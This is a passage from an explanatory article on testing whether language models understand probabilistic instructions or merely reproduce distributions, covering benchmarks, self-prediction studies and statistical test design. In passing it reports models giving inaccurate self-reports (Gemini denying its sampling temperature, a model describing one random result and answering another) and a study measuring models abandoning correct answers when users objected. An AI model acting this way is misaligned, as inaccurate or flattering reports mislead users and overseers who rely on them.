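The scenarios show how such a model could come first. In one, a program cleans up three unused objects, A, B and C, and the model has to say which name might appear in the log. The target is an even split, so a model that ignores the story and picks letters about equally often will pass. The target is also debatable, because an unspecified order need not be random. In another scenario, the program adds a random delay to two messages, but the prompt doesn't define the function that generates the delay,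 so nobody could work out how often each message should arrive first.

The shuffling score has a different weakness, because it depends only on which item comes first. With three items, a model could pick the first at random, always list the other two in the same order, and still pass, even though it would produce only three of the six possible orders.

### With reasoning switched on

Abaskohi and colleagues repeated the text and code tasks with reasoning for four models, but not for GPT-5.4 or Claude. KS@100 rose by 3.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 2.3 for Qwen3 32B and 1.0 for Nemotron, and didn't change for Qwen3.5 35B. They take the gains as a sign that the models have difficulty partly because they need to understand the distribution in the prompt. That may be right, but reasoning also adds randomly drawn text before the answer, which can make the answers more varied without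 improving the model's understanding of the task.

They also collected the numbers that appeared in the reasoning and scored them as if they were answers. For Qwen3.5 35B, 47% of the tasks passed when scored on 20 such numbers, compared with 17% when scored on its final answers. They conclude that this model "knows more than it says". But numbers in a chain of reasoning can be parameters from the prompt, intermediate results or rejected candidates. A mixture of these will be more spread out than one repeated answer, which makes a task more likely to pass whether or not the model considered the numbers as possible draws. For Nemotron and DeepSeek, the same procedure lowered the scores.

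### Learning a distribution from word endings

A model can also learn a distribution from its training text without learning what generates it. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (*Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, AAAI 2026) trained small models from scratch only on numbers from zero to two million, written out in English words. The researchers chose a distribution that made some numbers appear more often than others. Each model saw a sample a tenth the size of the full set of numbers, so it had to generalise to the rest.

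The models learned several distributions well, including an even one and one in which larger numbers were steadily more common. The most informative comparison is between two wave-shaped distributions with the same formula:

probability of x ∝ 1 + sin(2πx/T)

When T is 10, the pattern repeats every ten numbers. Numbers ending in 2 or 3 are about 40 times as common as those ending in 7 or 8. When T is 3, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 are about 14 times as common as those that leave a remainder of 2.

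The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Training reduced the divergence from 0.427 to 0.007 for the ten-number pattern. For the three-number pattern, it rose slightly, from 0.688 to 0.732, and the model gave neighbouring numbers nearly equal probabilities.

The ten-number pattern is easy to learn from the words, because the last word shows the last digit. The model only has to make "two" more likely than "seven" at the end of a number. The last word doesn't determine the remainder after division by 3, since 104, 204 and 304 all end in "four" but leave remainders of 2, 0 and 1. To get these right, the model would have to keep track of all the digits, for example by adding them up.

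The model had learned which words to favour at the end, but someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that it understood cycles in numbers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this kind of shortcut in image recognition, where a system may rely on texture or background because these happened to go with the right answer in training.

A test can also be too coarse to detect the failure. A model that gave every number the same probability would miss the three-number pattern. But because the pattern evens out over every three numbers, the gap in cumulative probability would never exceed one in two million, and the model would still pass the test used in UnpredictaBench.

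A good overall match can also hide errors on individual outcomes. The model trained on the even distribution came within 0.004 of it, but gave "one" far too much probability. Ranga and colleagues attribute this to how often "one" appears inside longer numbers, such as "one hundred and nine". The round numbers from ten to a hundred had the same problem. All these numbers are so few among the two million that their errors barely affect the overall match.

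These models had only about 6 million weights and had not been trained on ordinary English, so their failure doesn't show that large models would fail. Small networks can learn modular addition when researchers train them on it directly, which suggests that size was not the only obstacle. Larger models have also learned distinctions that smaller ones missed. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, compared statements such as "tigers are striped", which is true in principle, with "cars have radios", which is true only statistically. All the language models they tested were sensitive to how common a property was, but the earlier ones struggled to distinguish the two kinds of statement, while GPT-4 succeeded.

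### When success would be informative

Reproducing a distribution is good evidence of understanding only if a model without that understanding would probably have failed. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that the concept of understanding developed as a way to identify who will stay competent when circumstances change, and concludes that understanding "cannot be read off from predictive success alone". If a model samples correctly, we can therefore look for understanding by changing the circumstances and checking whether it still samples correctly.

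A test can use an unfamiliar target probability, since even splits and common percentages appear throughout the training text. Familiarity can affect performance even on tasks where it seems irrelevant. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better but still show the effect. An extreme target can also reveal that a model is ignoring the number altogether. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 68%.

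Success is even more informative if the model has to work out the proportions. One UnpredictaBench program draws two random numbers, x and y, from the same skewed distribution and prints x/(x + y). With the program's settings, x and y are often very unequal, so most results are close to 0 or 1, not near 0.5 as one might guess. Only about 37% fall between 0.25 and 0.75. A model whose answers followed this U shape would have to know or infer something that the prompt doesn't state. Neither the base nor the post-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B reproduced a U-shaped distribution of this type.

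Arabi and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea. They trained the Qwen model partly on prompts that stated the proportions of coloured balls in an urn, then removed the percentages so that it had to infer them from the urn's contents. They did the same with survey questions, where the model had to rely on the respondent's country. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts that stated the proportions, and 56% to 69% when the model had to infer them. The second result is better evidence of understanding, because the model could not achieve it by copying a percentage into its token probabilities.

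A model might still have memorised one process, so it also matters whether its answers change correctly when a premise changes. In the x/(x + y) program, one setting controls how skewed the two numbers are. Raising it from 0.6 to 6 turns the distribution of results from a U shape into a hump, with about 93% of results between 0.25 and 0.75. A model that had memorised a typical output for programs of this kind would probably miss this change. Other changes should make no difference to the answers, such as replacing an urn of 7 red and 3 blue balls with one of 70 red and 30 blue.

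Changing a premise can also expose a lucky match. For example, in experiments by Jang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B matched a 70/30 target but failed to match a fair coin. GPT-4o's responses shifted in the right direction when the percentages were swapped, although it never reproduced the distribution.

Finally, the draws should agree with the model's description of the distribution in a separate call. Jang and colleagues needed this check when they tried to make simulated survey respondents less uniform. They varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the respondent's description in the prompt, which reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. But as they point out, almost any added variety helps a model that would otherwise repeat itself.

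With Qwen3-8B, the answers moved closer to the distribution the model gave when asked to describe the population's answers. The distance fell from 0.51 to 0.29, while the distance from an even split was 0.36. If the extra variety were only noise, the answers should have drifted towards an even split. The differences between GPT-4o's simulated Democrats and Republicans also came to resemble the real ones more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. These results suggest that the new answers drew on information the models had about the population. That information need not be correct, because a model that describes a 60/40 split and then draws answers at 60/40 is consistent even if the survey found a different split.

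The check depends on what counts as the model's description. The same Qwen 2.5 1.5B could name most common distributions and give their parameters correctly. But when Arabi and colleagues asked it to write out the outcome probabilities for less common distributions, its lists were typically 0.71 away from the truth, about as inaccurate as its draws. A model's draws could match such a list and still be wrong, so agreement is better evidence of understanding when the description is correct and includes more than the distribution's name.

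## What can a single conversation establish?

If someone types "Say yes with probability 70%, otherwise no" into a chat window and the model replies "yes", they have learned very little. A model that always says "yes" would give this reply every time, and one that follows the instruction would give it 70% of the time, so the reply favours the first possibility by only about 1.4 to 1. A tester who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is a 59% chance that the model always says "yes".

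A "no" is more informative, because a model that always says "yes" could not have produced it. But a model that ignores the percentages and splits its answers evenly says "no" half the time, which is more often than a model that follows the instruction. Since the instruction allows both answers, no single answer can show whether the output distribution matches the target.

### Ten answers in one chat

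The obvious next step is to ask again in the same chat. In ten answers, a true 70% process gives exactly seven yeses about 27% of the time, six or eight about 43% of the time, and a total further from seven about 30% of the time. A tester who accepts only seven will therefore fail that process in about 73% of chats, but will always pass a model that counts its answers to reach exactly seven.

Getting seven yeses out of ten in one chat is weak evidence of counting, favoring it by less than 4 to 1. The evidence is much stronger if five separate chats each have exactly seven yeses, because a random process with a 70% chance of yes would do that with probability 0.27 to the fifth power, or about 0.0014. The order of the answers can strengthen the evidence further. Seven yeses and three noes can be arranged in 120 orders, and 56 of those have no adjacent noes. The random process would produce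 five chats that all have exactly seven yeses and no adjacent noes about once in 33,000 attempts.

Ten yeses in a row would be evidence against a 70% chance of yes, since independent draws at that rate produce such a run only 2.8% of the time. But after the first answer, the model's earlier answers are part of its prompt, so it may be repeating itself. Only the first answer comes from the same prompt as an independent call, so a chat with ten answers contains just one draw of the kind the instruction specifies.

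### Evidence that models keep count

Yang and Zhang asked models for two, three or ten answers in one reply. They plotted the share of "1" answers against the target share and scored how closely the curve resembled a sudden jump at 50%, from 0 for a perfect match with every target to 1 for a perfect jump. When models gave two answers, the first scored 0.96, and the second tended to correct the first.

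When all the answers in a reply were averaged, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 0.50 with two answers, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten. Counting would produce much the same improvement, so the lower scores don't establish that the model was getting closer to random draws. Two answers can contain only 0%, 50% or 100% ones, while ten allow steps of 10 percentage points. A model that always chose the available share closest to the target would score 0.50, 0.33 and 0.10 with two, three and ten answers.

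The number of "1"s per reply varies too little for a random process. With a target of 15% and ten answers per reply, a random process would give exactly one "1" in 35% of replies and three or more in 18%. Across 1,000 replies from each of five models, most models' counts clustered heavily at exactly one. Qwen 3 was the exception, with no "1" in 98.8% of its replies.

Xiangming Gu and colleagues found signs of counting in the order of the random digits that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated. They requested each digit separately and listed all the earlier ones in the prompt. The digits came out fairly evenly, but the model tended to jump away from recent values. When the prompt listed only the latest digit, the model mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. Anyone who knew the last digit could have guessed the next one better than chance.

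When the researchers asked for a whole list at once, the first values did not follow the target distribution across repeated lists. Lists from a normal distribution, for example, always began within a very small range. The start of a list therefore can't replace an independent draw, even when the finished list has roughly the right proportions.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, each question 30 times in one chat and 30 times in separate chats. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time in separate chats, but gave each digit about 10% of the time within one chat. Across the random-choice questions, GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% of responses in separate chats to 29% in one chat.

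Vo and colleagues describe this as the model removing its own bias. The totals do become more even, but a model that avoids its earlier answers is still partly predictable. The more interesting result for the question of understanding is that GPT-4o evidently distinguished requests for a random choice from requests for a preference. When asked for an opinion, it still gave its favourite answer in 68% of its replies within one chat, down from 89% in separate chats. In one example, it voted for Biden over Trump every time, but split its answers about evenly when asked to choose between them at random.

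Part of the spread may come from the repetition itself. On hard factual questions, which have only one right answer, the favourite's share also fell, from 68% to 39%. A model may respond to a repeated question as if its last answer was wrong.

### A thousand draws in one reply, or in a thousand calls

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of batch generation and independent calls. They tested 11 models on 15 distributions, from a 70/30 choice to heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common. For each distribution, they asked each model once for a list of 1,000 draws and also made 1,000 separate calls for one draw each, at temperature 1. A model passed if a statistical test did not reject its draws at the 1% level, so a perfect sampler would fail about one test in a hundred.

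With lists, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%). With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed none. The table gives each model's distance from the 70/30 target, for which the researchers' measure equals total variation distance.

| | Passed, lists | Passed, separate calls | 70/30 distance, list | 70/30 distance, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
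| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

A model that always gives the likelier answer should be 0.30 from the target. The reported 0.32 probably arises because Zhao and colleagues measured distances from a random reference sample, which would have contained about 68% ones. If so, five of the models gave the likelier answer in all or nearly all of their 1,000 calls. Llama 4 Scout had the only pass with separate calls, on the 70/30 choice, and its list was one of the worst. One pass in 165 tests could easily be a chance match between the target and the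 model's usual output.

The list results probably overstate how well models sample. The tests ignore order, so a list of 700 ones followed by 300 zeros would pass. The prompt asked for "independent samples", but a model can pass by keeping count, which makes each sample depend on the earlier ones.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that models did steadily worse on more complex distributions, but this goes further than their results. GPT-4o's lists passed for all three of the simplest distributions, none of the four in the middle group and three of the eight most complex. The average distances do increase with complexity, but they are measured in each distribution's own units, and some of the complex distributions cover a much wider range of values.

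They also conclude that asking for more draws makes the draws worse. This is plausible for lists, where DeepSeek and Kimi improved at first and then drifted away from the target. It can't be true of separate calls, because nothing in a call indicates how many others the researchers will make. More calls only make a constant mismatch easier to detect.

Changing the temperature or top-p didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o or Gemma 3, the two models tested this way. With separate calls, Gemma stayed at 0.32 on the 70/30 target at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.2. GPT-4o improved to 0.21 at 1.2, but some of its lists became unreadable at that setting.

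In a more practical test, six of the models each wrote 1,000 medical quiz questions, one per call, with instructions to distribute the correct answer evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS put it at C 55% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time. DeepSeek came closest to an even spread, with 17% to 37% at each position. The models also wrote descriptions of people in coats for an image generator, in which seven coat colours were supposed to be equally common. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

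Anyone who read a single quiz question from this experiment would have seen nothing wrong with it. C is an acceptable position for a correct answer, and only a set of questions can have its correct answers evenly distributed across positions.

### Questions that one reply can answer

Conceptual understanding is easier to test in one conversation, because some replies about probability are right or wrong. Suppose two unrelated days each have a 70% chance of rain, and a tester asks whether two wet days or exactly one is more likely. Two wet days are more likely, by 49% to 42%. A model that gives both figures and explains them has applied the concept to a case that the definition of 70% doesn't cover. The two figures are also much harder to guess than a "yes" would be.

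The tester can also include a deliberate error. Suppose a machine prints "yes" on each ticket with probability 70%, independently of the others, and "no" otherwise. The tester draws three "no" tickets, then claims that the next ticket is more likely than before to be a "yes". The model should object, because the chance is still 70%.

Warnings against this mistake are common in textbooks, so a model could object out of habit. The tester can check for this by making a similar claim that is true. Suppose a box holds ten tickets, seven marked "yes" and three marked "no". The tester has drawn three noes without putting them back and claims that the next ticket must be marked "yes". The model should now agree. A model that gets both claims right has distinguished independent draws from a quota, and following a 70/30 instruction differs from keeping count in the same way.

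The tester can also supply a random number, as in the experiments with seeds, and check the model's answer against it. But one number isn't enough if the model can choose its rule afterwards. Given 0.83, a model could answer "no" under the rule "yes below 0.7", or "yes" under the rule "yes above 0.3". Both rules give "yes" a 70% chance. The tester should ask the model to state its rule first, then supply several numbers and check the answers against that rule.

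These replies are also sampled from the model's output distribution, so the same model might make a mistake in the next chat. One correct reply shows that the model can answer correctly, but not how reliably it does so. The order of the questions matters too, because if the tester asks for an explanation of random choice before giving the 70/30 instruction, that explanation becomes part of the prompt and may change the answer.

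### One call with the token probabilities

A programmer who can see the token probabilities learns far more from one call than a person in a chat window does. If the answer comes first in the reply, the programmer can add up the probabilities for variant spellings of "yes" and "no", allow for the decoder's settings, and get the whole output distribution for that prompt. If that distribution is 93% "yes" and 7% "no" at temperature 1, its distance from the 70/30 target is 0.23, regardless of which word the decoder draws.

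One reading of a model's raw scores can reveal more than hundreds of its answers. Two hundred identical answers show only that the other answer probably comes up less than about 1.5% of the time. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the more likely answer's raw score was 14.75 higher than the other's, so GPT-4o would give the other answer about once in 2.5 million calls at temperature 1.

A reading of the model's probabilities applies only to the exact text that came before it. On the tenth turn of a chat, it gives the probabilities after nine particular answers, and the probabilities in a new chat may be quite different. If the model's reasoning has already concluded "yes", the reading mostly reflects that conclusion.

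### "I picked at random"

A model asked how it chose may reply that it picked at random. In one sense this is true whenever the temperature is above 0, because the decoder then draws each token at random. But it is equally true of a model that gives "yes" a probability of 99.9%. The tester wants to know what the probabilities were, and the text of the chat shows only which word was drawn. The network's internal states might retain some trace of the probabilities, so the model might be able to report them accurately, but a fluent answer is not evidence that it has done so.

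*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report is introspection only if the state it describes helped cause the report in an appropriate way. A model that merely imitates how people talk about themselves does not meet this condition. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini was running at its default sampling temperature but denied having one, adding that "traditional language models" do.

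A model's report of a random choice can also contradict the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, described a generator that returned 3 and then answered 8. People would probably also say "I picked at random" after naming the result of an imaginary coin toss, so the phrase is common in the text that models learn from, whether or not it was true of the person who wrote it.

### Can models predict how often they will give an answer?

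A forecast is easier to check than a report about a past choice, because a tester can compare it with what the model does in later runs. Models' forecasts have been poor so far. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models how often a given feature would appear if they answered the same prompt many times. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call at least one of a list of standard functions, but the code did so in only one of five samples. Five samples are few, but if the true rate were 92%, a result that low would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of five.

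Zeng and colleagues chose that example to illustrate failure, so it isn't typical. Their overall score covers nine kinds of prediction, such as whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. It is the average margin by which a model beats a simple rule that uses only the model's overall behaviour. If that rule is right 95% of the time, even perfect predictions score only 0.05, so a low score doesn't always mean poor predictions. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 0.147. Training improved the scores of three smaller models, but a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did.

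That result suggests that good predictions come mostly from general knowledge of how language models behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this more directly. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04 when the models read a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the researchers asked the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, the correlation was 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller models.

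*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews several earlier results that were more favourable. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were somewhat successful at predicting their own outputs, and in one experiment, models trained to predict themselves did better than other models trained to predict them. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, models were only marginally better than chance at predicting which one they would use. This task is the closest of these to a random choice, since nothing in the question favours either option.

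*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models could summarise, in one reply, the whole distribution of answers they might give to a factual question. It compared each summary with 50 answers that the model had actually given. The summaries did not consistently represent those answers better than a single ordinary reply did, even when the models reasoned first. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, often listed several possibilities when its actual answers all agreed. But nearly all the models wrote better summaries when they were shown 10 or 20 of their own answers, so the difficulty lay mainly in knowing what they would answer rather than in describing a distribution.

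None of these studies asked models to forecast their answers to a probabilistic instruction. Such a test would need careful wording, because a model that has just read "say yes with probability 70%" can predict 70% by copying the number. A model that always says "yes" would show self-knowledge only if it predicted that it would not follow the instruction. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a related task, in which a model predicts the probabilities it will state for two actions after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. Success would show that the model can predict its own statements, but not that it can predict how often it would choose each action.

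Someone can understand probability and still make a wrong forecast. For example, people who know what 79% means would probably not guess that 79% of them start an imaginary series of coin tosses with heads.

### What a posted transcript is worth

Two people could post accurate transcripts of GPT-4o that seem to support opposite conclusions about whether it chooses digits evenly. One asks for a random digit 30 times in the same chat and gets a nearly even spread. The other asks once in each of 30 new chats and gets 7 in about 21 of them. Only the second person has measured how the model chooses a digit when the chat contains no earlier answers.

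People also choose which transcripts to post. Suppose a model follows the 70/30 instruction perfectly and 1,000 people each try it in ten fresh chats. About 28 of them will get ten yeses, and any of them could post the results as proof that the model always says "yes". If a model instead says "yes" 97% of the time, about 30 of 1,000 people who try it once will get a "no", which someone could post as proof that it can randomise. A reader who sees only the post can't tell how many other attempts there were, and often can't see the model's version, its settings or any hidden instructions.

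A single transcript, if genuine, can refute a claim that a model never does something. One "no" refutes the claim that the model always says "yes", and one correct solution to an unfamiliar problem refutes the claim that it can only recite definitions. A transcript can also show that a model has made an error at least once, such as insisting that a 70% chance of rain means it will rain, a misconception Konold found in his students. But if a model is told to say "yes" with 70% probability, explains 70% correctly and then says "yes", the screenshot shows no error, because a model that understood the instruction and followed it perfectly would usually say "yes" too.

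## How should a test be built to separate understanding from reproduction?

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that its results support claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Published tests of language models often come with little evidence of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by a team that included 29 experts. Definitions of what was being measured came with 78% of the benchmarks, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with evidence that their tasks measured it, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

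Evaluators can easily make the same mistakes with probabilistic instructions. An evaluator who counts a model's yeses and reports the result as a score for "understanding probability" has mislabeled a measure of reproduction.

### Write down the claim first

Bean and colleagues advise test designers to define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives outside testers the same advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). For probability, the parts are conceptual understanding and reproduction. A usable claim might be that a particular model, at temperature 1 with reasoning switched off, can use a stated probability correctly in new problems but cannot reproduce it across independent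 calls.

The evaluator then decides which results would count against each half. A score below 80% on any task that tests understanding could count against the first half. A share of "yes" answers within 5 percentage points of the target, on most targets, could count against the second. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix them before seeing any answers.

It also helps to write down what each rival explanation predicts. A model that lacks the concept should fail at other tasks too, such as turning a random number into an answer. If the model has misread the request, a clearer request should help. If it understands the request but can't set its token probabilities correctly, it should do well on everything except the draws. All three predict an unbroken run of "yes" after a plain 70/30 instruction, so that result alone can't distinguish them.

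### Five tasks for the same distribution

The closest existing design comes from Jang and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o both to draw from five distributions and to describe them. The average total variation distance was 0.52 for the single draws and 0.03 for the descriptions. But the model only had to restate numbers from the prompt to describe each distribution. A better design keeps the distribution the same and makes the questions about it harder. For a 70% target, the tasks might look like this:

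| Task | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | "We will send this instruction in 1,000 separate requests. What should the replies look like? Would three noes in a row be a bad sign?" | About 700 yeses; no, that will happen many times by chance |
| Recognise | Of three records of 100 answers, one has 71 yeses in irregular order, one has 70 in a repeating pattern and one has 54 in irregular order. Which looks most like independent draws at 70%? | The first |
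| Calculate | "How likely are at least nine yeses in ten draws?" | About 15% |
| Convert | "State a rule for turning a number between 0 and 1 into an answer, then apply it to 0.31, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.98." | Yes, yes, no, no, if the rule is "yes below 0.7" |
| Draw | "Say yes with probability 70%, otherwise no," in 1,000 independent calls | Between 65% and 75% yes |

Each question needs its own conversation so that no answer influences another. The recognition task offers a choice between clearly different records because a yes-or-no question about a single record can be ambiguous. For example, a model might reject a fair coin after seeing 48 ones in 100 draws because it thinks a 48% coin fits better. That judgement is reasonable, but Xiao and colleagues' scoring would count the rejection as an error.

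The evaluator should repeat the tasks with several targets, including unfamiliar ones such as 63/37. Bean and colleagues point out that exams which forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them don't predict how it will do with awkward numbers. Results on 50/50 and 70/30 may be unrepresentative for a similar reason. Some prompts should also require the model to work out the proportion, as in the gene problem.

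Forty questions per task would be too few. A model that answers 36 of 40 correctly scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 96%, which includes the 80% threshold. If it answers 72 of 80 correctly, the score is still 90%, but the interval narrows to 81% to 95%. Ten questions on each of eight targets would be a reasonable minimum. Most of the answers are simple to mark, but the explanations need a judge. If the judge is another language model, a person should check a sample of its marks.

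### What each pattern of results supports

| Explain | Calculate, recognise | Convert | Draw | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The model understands the probability but can't reproduce it |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | It understands the probability but has trouble turning it into a rule for choosing |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | It has probably memorised an explanation |
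| Fail | Pass | Pass | Either | It understands more than it can put into words, or the question was unclear |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | It reproduces the distribution without showing any understanding |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | It probably lacks the concept, provided that it can handle the answer format |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | It has both abilities, at least for these targets |

A model may also pass the calculations and fail the recognition task, or the reverse. The mistakes then matter more than the score. A model that often picks the record with the repeating pattern may understand proportions but not independence. One that picks the record with 54 yeses may just be bad at counting, which is a performance factor the evaluator can remove by giving the totals.

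The pattern in which only the draws succeed needs checking on other targets, because a model can match one target by luck.

### Controls

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Reword the prompt, reverse the order of the options, swap the percentages | The result depends on one wording, on an option's position or on a favourite answer |
| Replace "yes" and "no" with invented words such as "dax" and "wug" | The result comes from associations with familiar words |
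| Leave out the probabilities | The model would have answered the same way without the instruction |
| Ask for "yes" 100% or 0% of the time | The model can't handle the answer format |
| State that the test will score frequencies over many separate calls | The model took the instruction as a request for the likelier answer |
| Switch reasoning on and off | Written reasoning causes the failure or the success |
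| Switch tools on and off | A random number generator accounts for the success |
| Record the temperature, the other settings and the model version | The decoder caused the failure |
| Put a true random generator through the same scoring | The scoring is faulty or too strict |
| Give people the same tasks | The tasks demand more than people can do |

Jang and colleagues' experiments show why several of these are necessary. Without the swapped-percentages test, GPT-4o would have appeared to ignore the 70/30 instruction, because it also answered A in all 200 calls when the prompt gave no probabilities. It could handle the format, since it answered 5 in all 200 calls when the researchers told it to always answer 5.

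A control can work on one target and not on another. The prompt that told GPT-4o about its earlier answers reduced the distance on a fair coin from 0.48 to 0.31 but didn't help on a 70/30 target. A prompt with four silent steps reduced the fair-coin distance to 0.11 but made no difference at 70/30. An evaluator who tried these prompts only on a fair coin would have overestimated how well they work.

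A test that rewords its questions has to change more than their punctuation. In Jang and colleagues' survey experiment, changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words added less than 1% as much variety to GPT-4o's answers as changes to order and phrasing did.

The evaluator should report the results for each wording separately. If a model always answers "yes" to seven of ten wordings and "no" to the other three, its pooled answers are 70% "yes", even though it chose none of them randomly.

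If the token probabilities are available and the model answers without reasoning first, one call per wording is enough. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used this method for choices between pairs of moral scenarios. It took the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from one call for each order of presentation and rescaled them to sum to one. The evaluator in a test of reproduction should also report the probabilities before rescaling, because rescaling hides any tendency to give neither answer.

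The nearest human equivalent to the draws is to ask many people once each, which measures the group rather than any one person. The other four tasks allow a more direct comparison if people and models get matching instructions, examples and motivation, as Millière and Rathkopf recommend.

Controls matter as much when the model succeeds as when it fails. As *Language Models as Models of Language* explains for grammar tests, high accuracy doesn't establish competence unless the tester has ruled out shallow shortcuts.

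### How many calls are enough?

If a model says "yes" with probability p, the 95% margin of error around its observed share in n calls is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.7 and 100 calls, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/100), or about 9 percentage points, so a perfect 70% sampler could easily give 62 or 78 yeses. With 1,000 calls the margin is 2.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many calls.

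The evaluator also needs to know how likely the test is to detect a model that misses the target. This probability is called the test's *power*, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To distinguish a true share of 65% from a target of 70%, using a 5% significance level, the number of calls is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.05]² ≈ 675

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a true share of 60% would take about 170 calls, while detecting 69% would take about 16,600.

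These numbers are affordable when the answers are short, but long reasoning would cost much more. Abaskohi and colleagues spent about $300 on model calls for all the experiments in their paper, even though a full run of their benchmark takes 44,800 calls per model.

The more controls a test includes, the more likely a perfect sampler is to fail one by chance. At the 5% level, it fails a single test one time in 20, but it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which comparisons will settle the claim and treat the others as exploratory.

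### Choosing a test of fit

The *chi-square test* suits answers that fall into categories. For each answer, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. With 78 yeses and 22 noes in 100 calls and a 70/30 target:

(78 − 70)²/70 + (22 − 30)²/30 ≈ 3.05

This model passes because its total is below 3.84, the cutoff for rejecting the target at the 5% level when there are two possible answers. With 80 yeses, the total would be 4.76 and the model would fail.

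The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* suits numbers on a continuous scale. It compares the observed and expected shares of draws at or below each value, and finds the largest gap. With 100 draws, the test rejects the target at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 0.136. It doesn't suit unordered categories, because the size of the gap depends on the order in which they are listed. Suppose four colours should be equally common, and a model gives red 35 times, blue 15, green 35 and yellow 15. In that order, the largest gap is 0.10 and the model passes. If the evaluator lists green before blue, the gap is 0.20 and the same answers fail. The chi-square total is 16 in either order, well above the limit of 7.81 for four categories.

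The evaluator should compare the draws with the exact target distribution where possible. For continuous distributions, Zhao and colleagues compared 1,000 draws from each model with 1,000 draws from a program. The program's draws also have random error, which raises the gap needed to reject a model's draws at the 1% level from about 0.05 to 0.07.

Passing either test doesn't prove that the model matches the target. With 20 calls, the chi-square test rejects the 70/30 target only if the model gives fewer than 10 or more than 18 yeses. A model that ignores the percentages and answers yes or no with equal probability would pass about 59% of the time. Making fewer calls weakens the test and makes it easier to pass, so an evaluator who hopes for success has an incentive to make too few.

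With a very large sample, the test rejects models for trivial errors. A model that says "yes" 69.5% of the time instead of 70% is accurate enough for nearly any purpose, but a test on 100,000 calls would typically give a p-value below 0.001. Abaskohi and colleagues found that models passed fewer tasks when the test used 500 or 1,000 of their answers than when it used 100, but this doesn't mean that the models drew less accurately.

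Zhao and colleagues used a 1% significance level to avoid treating minor deviations as failures in samples of 1,000. A stricter level doesn't solve the problem, because even a minor deviation becomes significant at any fixed level if the sample is large enough. The number of passes also depends on an arbitrary choice of level. Kimi K2's lists passed for two of the 15 distributions at the 5% level, three at 1% and five at 0.5%. Abaskohi and colleagues' measure, KS@N, uses a still more lenient pass threshold of 0.0001.

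### Setting an equivalence margin

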